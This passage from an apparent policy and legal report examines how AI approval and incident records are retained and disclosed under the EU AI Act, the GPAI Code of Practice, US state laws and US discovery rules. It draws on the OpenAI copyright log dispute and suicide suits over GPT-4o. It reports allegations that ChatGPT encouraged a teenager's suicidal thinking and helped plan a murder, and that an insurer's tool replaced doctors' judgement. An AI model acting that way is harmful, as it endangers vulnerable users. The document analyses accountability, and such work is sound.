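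The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers such as the hospital to follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs, but not to record why they adopted it. The hospital's 300 test conversations are not part of the supplier's ten-year file unless the supplier obtained them. At best they count as logs, which the hospital could delete after six months, long before the patient was harmed.

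Article 27 partly fills this gap. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. A hospital would have to describe how it will use the assistant, who might be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must also notify the national regulator of the result. If the assessment relied on a nurse to catch bad advice, an investigator could check whether a nurse was on duty. But the hospital can finish the assessment without comparing the assistant with the alternatives or explaining why 300 conversations were enough.

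### How long the triage records would last

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, a reproduction of the official text, the ten years run from the day the system went on the market or into service, so the supplier can't shorten them by retiring the assistant. The required period for logs is much shorter, at six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the matching rule for deployers show. The article doesn't specify when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that they run from the day the system made each entry.

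| Date | Event | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2029 | The assistant goes on the market and the hospital approves it | The ten years for technical documentation begin |
| 10 March 2030 | A patient comes to harm | The six-month minimum for that day's logs begins |
| June 2030 | The supplier retires the version | The documentation duty continues |
| 10 September 2030 | Six months have passed since the harm | The supplier and the hospital may be free to delete that day's logs |
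| 20 November 2030 | The hospital receives a complaint | The documentation remains, but the logs may not |
| 5 February 2039 | Ten years have passed since the assistant went on the market | The duty to keep the documentation ends |

The logs could lawfully be deleted 71 days before anyone complained, while the test reports would be kept for more than eight years after the complaint. For an investigation of the approval, losing the logs is better than losing the test reports, because the investigator could still learn what the supplier tested and what risks it accepted. But the investigator would lack the evidence of how those risks turned out on 10 March, including whether the assistant gave the advice at all.

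The ten-year retention rule also has weaknesses. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but Article 18 doesn't expressly require it to keep every superseded version. Annex IV calls for a description of relevant changes, but a description written in 2031 is a poor substitute for the file as it stood in 2029. If the provider goes out of business, Article 18 leaves each EU country to decide how the documents remain available.

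Six months is only the minimum time for keeping logs. Both the supplier and the hospital must choose a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". This system advises emergency patients, some of whom will not realise for months that the advice was bad. If the hospital's own figures showed that a third of serious complaints arrive more than six months after treatment, a six-month period would be very hard to defend. A nine-month period would have preserved the log in this case. The investigator should ask who chose the period and whether they looked at the complaint figures, because the choice affects safety and the hospital may have recorded its reasons.

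A finding that six months was too short would not restore the deleted log, but it would give a regulator grounds for criticism and perhaps a penalty. The duty is most likely to help if hospitals and suppliers take it seriously when they write the contract.

Other laws can shorten or lengthen this period. EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and Articles 19 and 26(6) both allow that law to override the six-month minimum. Data protection law can also allow a longer period. Investigating harm to patients is a legitimate purpose, but the hospital should be able to explain why it needs the whole conversation rather than part of it.

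Medical record laws usually require longer retention. In Germany, those who treat patients must generally keep the patient's file for ten years after treatment ends. If the triage conversation was part of that file, the hospital would have to keep it until at least March 2040, even if the AI Act allowed earlier deletion. Whether it was part of the file may depend on whether the software copied it into the hospital's records system. The EU's medical device rules also require manufacturers to keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market, which could extend the supplier's duty past February 2039. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives both organisations another reason to keep evidence they may need in court.

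The supplier could also have lighter duties if the assistant is a medical device. Where product laws already offer equal or better protection, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit several of the AI Act's requirements, including those on documentation and the provider's logs. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus does not let the Commission limit the hospital's duty to keep logs under Article 26.

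### Written reasons for releasing the most capable models

The rules for general-purpose models come closer to requiring a decision record. All providers, except some providers of open-source models, must document how they trained and tested their models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

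*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns those briefly stated duties into a procedure. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show they comply with the Act.

Measure 4.1 requires a company to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model hasn't reached. The company must justify these tiers. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and people can get round safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment.

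A recorded limit and safety margin give an investigator a standard to compare with the test result. Suppose a company's limit is that novices using its model complete no more than 40% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task, and its safety margin is five percentage points. The result should then be no higher than 35%. If the tests show 38% and the company releases the model anyway, the investigator knows that the decision to release it needs explaining. If the company changed the limit shortly before the release, that should be visible too, because the Code requires a dated log of every change to the company's framework, including how and why it changed.

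The reasons themselves belong in a Model Report, which the company prepares before release. Measure 7.2 requires three things in it:

1. a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable
2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
3. a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision

The second item also makes it easier to judge what the company did after the release. Suppose the justification depends on a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and the report lists a reliable way around the filter as a condition that would undermine the justification. If someone publishes such a method in April and the company does nothing until July, the April date matters as much as the original release date. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report once it has reasonable grounds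 to think the justification no longer holds. For a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before releasing the change.

The report must also identify the model versions on offer and provide the system prompt, which Annex IV doesn't explicitly require for high-risk systems. Measure 7.3 also requires all the relevant evaluation results, a description of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Readers can use the samples to see whether the tests were realistic, but five are too few to check a low failure rate. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more. Companies must also provide any transcripts that materially affected their understanding of a risk.

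A company could meet most of these requirements and still reveal little about the people involved. The Code requires a description of how the company decided, but not minutes, dissenting views or the names of everyone whose agreement counted. It also requires clear responsibilities at each level of the company. A company is presumed to have met this requirement if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk isn't also in charge of research or products. This part of the Code is evidently hard to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on it because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

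Measure 10.1 of the Code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. A separate list covers the "key decisions" in assessing and reducing risks, but the Code sets no retention period for that list. Companies can keep this information in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks.

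That is convenient for the company but makes reconstruction harder. A summary of key decisions compiled in 2030 is an after-the-fact explanation, even if every document behind it dates from 2029. The person compiling it will know what went wrong and has to choose which documents to include. An investigator should ask for the original documents, with their dates and authors, and use the summary only to find them.

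Like the companies' own frameworks, the Code is mainly about catastrophes. Its specified systemic risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a Model Report on the language model inside the triage assistant would probably contain little about triage.

### Who signed the Code and who sees the reports

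The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI has promised to record the conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, a promise that closely follows Measure 7.2.

Under Article 55 of the Act, a company that hasn't signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It doesn't have to write a Model Report in the Code's form, so its file might arrange the evidence differently and contain no separate statement of reasons. But it would have trouble showing that it had assessed and reduced the risks if it couldn't explain why it thought the remaining ones acceptable. Even for companies that have signed, the Code states that following it is not conclusive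 evidence of compliance.

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They can sometimes deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but they must still send an interim version without delay that includes the reasons for proceeding. This is probably the most valuable rule in the Code for a later investigator, because it puts a copy of the reasons outside the company's control at about the time of release. The company then can't improve them unnoticed after an accident.

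Outsiders see much less. A company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Act also requires authorities to protect confidential material. The hospital, the patient and a journalist would therefore have to rely on any public summary unless they had another legal way to get the full report. The full report may give a reason for the release even if the summary doesn't.

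### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident creates new records. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident as soon as the provider establishes that a link with the system is reasonably likely. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

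According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not this duty. Article 73 is therefore formally in force, but it probably applies to few, if any, systems before December 2027.

In the triage case, the reporting deadline would run from awareness of the incident rather than from the harm. If nobody knows of the incident before the complaint on 20 November 2030, the hospital must then immediately inform the supplier, followed by the national regulator and any importer or distributor. If the supplier learns of it the same day, it has until 5 December to report it. The first official report could therefore come nearly nine months after the harm, even if every party meets its deadlines.

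After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. It can still replace a faulty system prompt, but it should save the old one and inform the authorities before it starts experimenting. The rule would not have preserved the version that advised the patient, because the supplier retired it in June, when it had nothing to report, but it could protect whatever the supplier had stored.

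If the assistant is a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and the manufacturer reports the patient's injury under the EU's medical device rules instead. Those rules contain an almost identical limit on altering the device. An investigator who finds no report under the AI Act should therefore check the medical device regulator's files before concluding that the manufacturer didn't report the injury.

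Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft in September. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes reporting as an early warning system and a way to make providers accountable. Companies could comment until 7 November, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The draft is not binding, so anyone relying on its examples should check whether a final version has changed them.

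Providers of models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports. Signatories of the Code must report serious harm to a person's health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10 days. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the document, whichever is later.

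A company can't analyse inputs it has already deleted. Samwald and colleagues warn that this information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, and they want companies to start tracking it beforehand. The resulting rule is weaker than the warning, because the Code doesn't require companies to keep every prompt. It is also not entirely clear which events companies must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

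### What the authorities can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, and this can include access to the source code. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have been available since August 2026, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes their first test.

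The Code requires companies to protect a model's parameters until they publish or securely delete them, which implies that deletion is allowed. If a company deletes a retired model, the Commission could have a complete Model Report but no model on which to rerun the evaluations.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office additional powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained it. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy records, and ask staff to explain facts or documents. It can also order the company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. When investigating an approval, staff explanations may be as valuable as the documents, if they are collected before staff have agreed on a common account.

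A retention order can't recover deleted records, so it would be most useful in the first days after an incident, while a 30-day log still exists. The triage assistant would probably fall outside these powers, because they don't cover systems related to medical devices or systems built on another company's model. Its supplier would answer to the national regulator, which can demand the technical documentation and, where necessary, the data used for training and testing.

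Authorities also can't share everything they obtain. The AI Office may use information it gathers under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. The patient might benefit from a public finding but could not expect to receive the supplier's file.

### How the American rules compare

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and they must publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new one. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law gives the public more information than the Code guarantees, but no regulator automatically receives a full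 statement of why the company deployed the model.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a stronger rule on test records. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

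The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. An auditor's working papers could be excellent evidence of what a company knew before a release. Those standards and the companies' contracts with their auditors will determine how long the papers are kept and whether an investigator can see them.

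## Evidence obtained through lawsuits

A harmed patient usually has no right to read the file that a supplier gives its regulator, but can obtain some of the same records by suing. In American courts, a pretrial stage called discovery lets each side compel the other to hand over evidence, including internal emails and test results. Suppose the hospital with the triage assistant is in the United States, and the patient sues both the hospital and the supplier for negligence.

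### What each side can demand

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can demand information that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the burden of producing the information against its likely benefit, and considers how much is at stake and which side already has access to the records. A demand for everything the hospital ever wrote about AI would probably fail. A request for the papers its committee received before 5 February 2029 would probably be easier to justify, because the set is small and limited by date, and the papers bear directly on what the hospital knew.

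Most evidence comes from document requests, which cover records a party controls. The patient could also send a subpoena to a company outside the lawsuit, such as the one that trained the underlying model. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. They can depose the company itself by listing topics, and the company must then send someone prepared to testify to what it knows about them. This helps when the people who approved a system have left.

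A company deposition is a good way to find out which records exist, but the witness may have had no part in the decision, so it is a poor way to learn anyone's motives. The patient's lawyers need to question the committee's chair to learn why the chair voted yes.

Evidence produced in discovery often stays private because judges routinely issue protective orders that limit who can see confidential material. The patient's lawyers and experts might be allowed to read the supplier's test reports, but not the patient or the other hospitals using the assistant. If the case then settles, perhaps only a few dozen people will know why the assistant was approved, and they won't be allowed to share the reasons publicly.

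### When the duty to preserve begins

An organisation must start preserving evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. It then has to suspend routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to keep anything that may be relevant. In the triage case, the duty would probably begin with the complaint of 20 November 2030, long after a log kept for only 30 days had been deleted. But if a nurse had reported the injury on 11 March and the hospital's lawyers had discussed a possible claim that week, the duty would have begun while the log still existed. Whether the deletion breached the duty can therefore depend on the date of the first internal incident report.

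Rule 37(e) applies when a party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records that it should have kept, lost them as a result, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss damages the other side's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that damage. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the records. Carelessness isn't enough, so the absence of a severe penalty is very weak evidence of what the missing records contained.

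### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The largest public dispute over AI logs as evidence is in a copyright case that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 over their use of its articles. A dozen similar suits went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted work is "fair use", which needs no permission. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has handled most of the arguments about discovery.

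| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete |
| 26 September 2025 | The general duty to keep new logs ends |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations |
| 15 December 2025 | OpenAI produces them, heavily redacted |
| 5 January 2026 | Stein upholds the order to produce them |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs |
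| 9 July 2026 | The news publishers ask for sanctions |

The preservation order applied even to chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Stein left the order in place in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

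That inference means that any investigation relying on surviving logs may be biased. If users delete 10% of ordinary conversations but 50% of those in which an assistant gave dangerous advice, the rate of dangerous advice in the remaining logs will be about 44% too low. Keeping everything avoids this bias but reduces the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In October 2025 the court ended the general duty to keep logs, with effect from late September, although OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and some logs linked to the publishers.

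The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but agreed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI chose the sample at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024, leaving out business and API customers, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. In a December 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) called the scale of the disclosure "irreconcilable" with proportionality and contended that at least 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. Wang replied that conversations without any copied text could still bear on fair use, and found the production "both relevant and proportional", Press Gazette reported.

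She was surely right about that, because estimating how often a model does something requires the conversations in which it didn't. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those, but Stein upheld Wang's refusal to accept this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A search would also have let OpenAI decide what counted as a match.

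### The sanctions motion

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, accused OpenAI of obstructing discovery for two years. They say it deleted billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They also say it kept deleting conversations after the order of May 2025, and so had to replace more than a million in the sample. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The first version of the sample OpenAI produced had more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions five weeks later.

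The most serious accusation concerns a May 2025 declaration in which OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, told the court that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The publishers say his second deposition, in April 2026, showed that OpenAI already had such tools and had used them on tens of millions of conversations in an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The public version of the motion redacts most of that testimony, so outsiders can't check whether the tools could have done the kind of search that OpenAI said it couldn't do.

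Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition*, found that Monaco was "not sufficiently prepared" for his first deposition, which led to the second. This finding independently supports the publishers' complaint about delay, but it doesn't establish that anybody lied.

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI relying on the sample, find that complete logs would have shown substantial copying, tell the jury so, and award them their costs. They rely partly on Rule 37(e) and partly on a separate rule against disobeying court orders. The second rule doesn't always require proof of an intent to hide evidence, so a preservation order is worth seeking even where the duty to preserve already exists.

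OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal answer in August, OpenAI said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the Times, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, of deleting records of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December 2026.

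OpenAI is using the sample in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations. The replacements probably don't change that count much. Even if the roughly 1.7 million missing conversations had contained copies at ten times the usual rate, the total would have been about 43. But a verbatim match is a narrow test. The publishers mainly complain that the sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web, and those conversations could compete with a newspaper without repeating it word for word.

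### What the logs leave out about an approval

The 24 copies show some of ChatGPT's behaviour but not why OpenAI thought it fit to release. Conversations from December 2022 onwards can't have influenced the first release of ChatGPT, which was in November 2022. They could have influenced later releases, including GPT-4o in May 2024, but only if somebody at OpenAI analysed them and the results reached the people who decided whether to release the model.

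An investigator might learn more from Project Giraffe than from all the logs. An internal evaluation has a date, an author and readers. If it revealed a serious problem a month before a release, the investigator would want to know who saw the finding and what they did about it.

The March 2026 order covered both kinds of evidence. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the 88 million extra logs came from before OpenAI added a filter against reproducing protected text. Comparing them with later logs could show how well the filter worked. Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal. Even a few sentences there could explain why the company added the filter, or why it hadn't done so earlier, which the logs don't show.

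### The GPT-4o launch in court

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself that April. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents have the conversations, which they found on his phone, but they lack OpenAI's internal records of GPT-4o's release.

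Their complaint claims that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event. Part of this has support from both sides. In July 2024 The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints, and that the company had sent out launch party invitations before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said.

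A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the team had a single week for the tests and agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", but said it was long enough to complete them. The representative added that leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners".

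If the fallback was real, the fixed launch date looks much less reckless, because OpenAI had a tested version ready to release instead. Discovery could settle this fairly easily, since there should be messages about the plan from April 2024 and results for the earlier version. The Post's article doesn't report that OpenAI had planned months of testing, so the Raines also need the original schedule, from before anyone chose the launch date.

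A bigger gap in the argument is that the rushed protocol covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Another month of those tests would probably have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager over thousands of messages. To connect the one-week schedule with Adam's death, his parents would need evidence that OpenAI also cut tests of conversations like his. If OpenAI had never planned such tests, that would be a different and arguably stronger criticism, because the launch date would not explain their absence.

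Approvals after the May 2024 launch also matter, because Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 and OpenAI updated GPT-4o more than once while he was using it. The April 2025 update that made the model more flattering can't have affected him, because it came two weeks after he died.

In October 2025 the Raines added a claim that depends less on the length of testing. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped telling its models to refuse to discuss self-harm and began telling them to keep such conversations going. The written guidelines are dated, so an investigator should be able to find out who approved the change and why. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason, since cutting off someone in crisis can also do harm. An investigator would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI gave that reason at the time and asked a clinician about it.

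Seven more suits over GPT-4o followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. They repeat the claim about compressed testing, and their lawyers quoted the word "squeezed" from the Post's article. All eight complaints rely on the same newspaper report, so they count as one source for the claim. Newer suits make broader accusations. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes one from November 2026, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan his murder, and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety.

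By early December 2026, these suits did not appear to have made public any test schedule, risk scorecard or launch memo for GPT-4o. OpenAI may have given some of these to the plaintiffs under a protective order. The best public evidence on the May 2024 approval is still the Post's article, in which the two sides disagree about whether a week was enough.

### An insurer's decision to use nH Predict

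*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a federal case in Minnesota, is about an adopter's decision to use a prediction tool. UnitedHealth runs private Medicare plans, which insure mostly older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth made the tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families who sued in November 2023 say UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth says the tool helps guide care and does not make coverage decisions.

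The families allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on patients winning about nine out of ten appeals against a denial. This is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy, because the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, and the outcomes of the other 998 had they been appealed are unknown. People with strong cases are also presumably more likely to appeal. The high success rate did give UnitedHealth a reason to look into the denials, if anyone there was tracking appeals.

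In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If UnitedHealth adopted the tool as a guide and managers later told staff to stay close to its estimates, as the families allege, the approval wouldn't cover how staff used it.

UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery, but in 2026 the court ordered it to produce internal documents about nH Predict. These reportedly include policies on how staff should use the tool and records of why the company bought naviHealth. The patients' own claim files could show what happened to each of them, but not why UnitedHealth adopted the tool. An acquisition paper that promised savings from shorter stays would be good evidence that money was one of the reasons, but to prove that UnitedHealth thought the estimates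 were wrong, the families would need whatever accuracy tests its managers had seen.

The case is unusual because the supplier and the adopter belong to the same group, so one defendant can produce both sets of records.

### What privilege protects

A party can withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. American courts also protect "work product", meaning material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the supplier's lawyer to say that the assistant failed a test, the patient can't demand the email but can demand the test results and ask the engineer about them.

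Companies sometimes route ordinary business documents through lawyers in the hope of protecting them from disclosure. Capital One, an American bank, tried a version of this after a 2019 data breach that affected about 100 million people in the United States. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to investigate incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant did the same kind of work but reported to the lawyers. Customers who sued asked for Mandiant's report.

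The court ordered Capital One in 2020 to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach, because the bank would have needed a very similar report even if nobody had sued. Capital One had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business costs, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The same reasoning could apply to an AI supplier's report on why a model failed. It would apply even more clearly to a risk report written before the release, which a company needs to decide whether to release the model.

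The dispute over OpenAI's book datasets had the opposite result. OpenAI had trained earlier models on two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which the law firm Sterne Kessler describes as made from pirated books downloaded from Library Genesis, an illegal online library. OpenAI deleted both in 2022, according to *NYC judge*, Annese's article for the New York Daily News, which is itself a plaintiff. Authors suing the company wanted to know why. A deliberate attempt to hide infringement could raise the damages to as much as $150,000 per book.

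OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason for the deletion, then said it could not disclose any reasons without revealing legal advice. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the disputed Slack messages and emails because they weren't legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). OpenAI (2025) argued that it had not given up the right to keep its lawyers' own messages about the deletion secret, because it had never relied on their advice as a defence.

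Wang disagreed in November. She held that OpenAI had waived the privilege through its changing statements and its denial of wilful infringement. She rejected a separate argument that the lawyers' advice had furthered a crime or fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI copyright cases. Judge Stein (2026) reversed the finding of waiver in February, writing, "Simply put, OpenAI did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege" (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge*, 2026).

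Outsiders may therefore never learn why OpenAI deleted the datasets. A company can have good reasons to ask a lawyer about deleting something, so they shouldn't assume wrongdoing. If a release depended on legal advice, as in the disputed clearance that Mira Murati described in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the main reason for approving it could also stay secret, even if every test result became public. An investigator can still establish that somebody asked for advice, when, and what the company did next.

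### Does disclosure make companies write less?

Companies and their lawyers often argue that if outsiders can obtain candid records, employees will stop writing them, and everyone will know less. This is a reason against disclosure only if employees expect outsiders to read what they write, write less because of it, and leave out information more valuable than what disclosure reveals.

The expectation is reasonable because OpenAI's employees have seen courts order the release of Slack messages and a journal, and any company's lawyers can point to those orders.

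There is also good evidence that some people write less. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers, worried by rulings like the one against Capital One, often tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a report at all. But lawyers give this advice after a breach, when a lawsuit is almost certain. An approver in February 2029 has a product to ship and doesn't know that anyone will be harmed.

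Hospitals offer some evidence against the claim that lawsuits simply silence people. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed and interviewed hospital staff responsible for safety and risk. She found that hospitals had become more open about errors despite the threat of lawsuits, and that they sometimes learned from lawsuits about problems their own reporting had missed. People who manage risk may overestimate their own hospital's openness, but her findings are still hard to reconcile with that claim.

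If employees do write less, they will probably leave out the most valuable information first. They have no reason to fear recording a clean test result, but a tester who thinks a model is unsafe may say so by phone instead of in writing. The doubt would then be missing from the record and might not reach the approver either. This is the strongest part of the argument, because it means disclosure could make the approvals themselves worse.

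Disclosure can help injured patients even if it discourages employees from writing frankly. Suppose employees would write 100 frank messages about a release if they felt safe from disclosure, and only 60 if they didn't. The company might make better decisions with the extra 40, but an injured patient who can obtain 60 is better off than one who can obtain none. Writing less also hurts the company, which needs records to repeat its tests and brief new staff. A hospital accused of carelessness will struggle to show that it was careful without records, and Delaware's courts have been willing to hold missing board records against directors.

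The law can also protect some documents more than others. A 2005 federal statute shields the analysis that American hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which collect reports of errors so that others can learn from them, but it doesn't shield patients' original records. A similar rule for AI would protect a frank review written after an accident but leave the approval file open to discovery. This seems sensible, because the chilling effect is best documented for later reviews, which also contain the least evidence of what the approvers knew.

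### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Claimants in European courts have generally had much weaker powers to demand documents. The new Product Liability Directive strengthens those powers for people harmed by defective products, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, once each country has written it into national law. The triage assistant of February 2029 would be covered if the hospital were in the EU.

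A patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is long and technical, such as a million lines of test output. The supplier can also ask for evidence from the patient.

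If the supplier fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. This presumption does not require a finding of intent, unlike the harshest American penalty for lost records. The supplier can rebut it by showing that the assistant was safe. The patient must prove the injury and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

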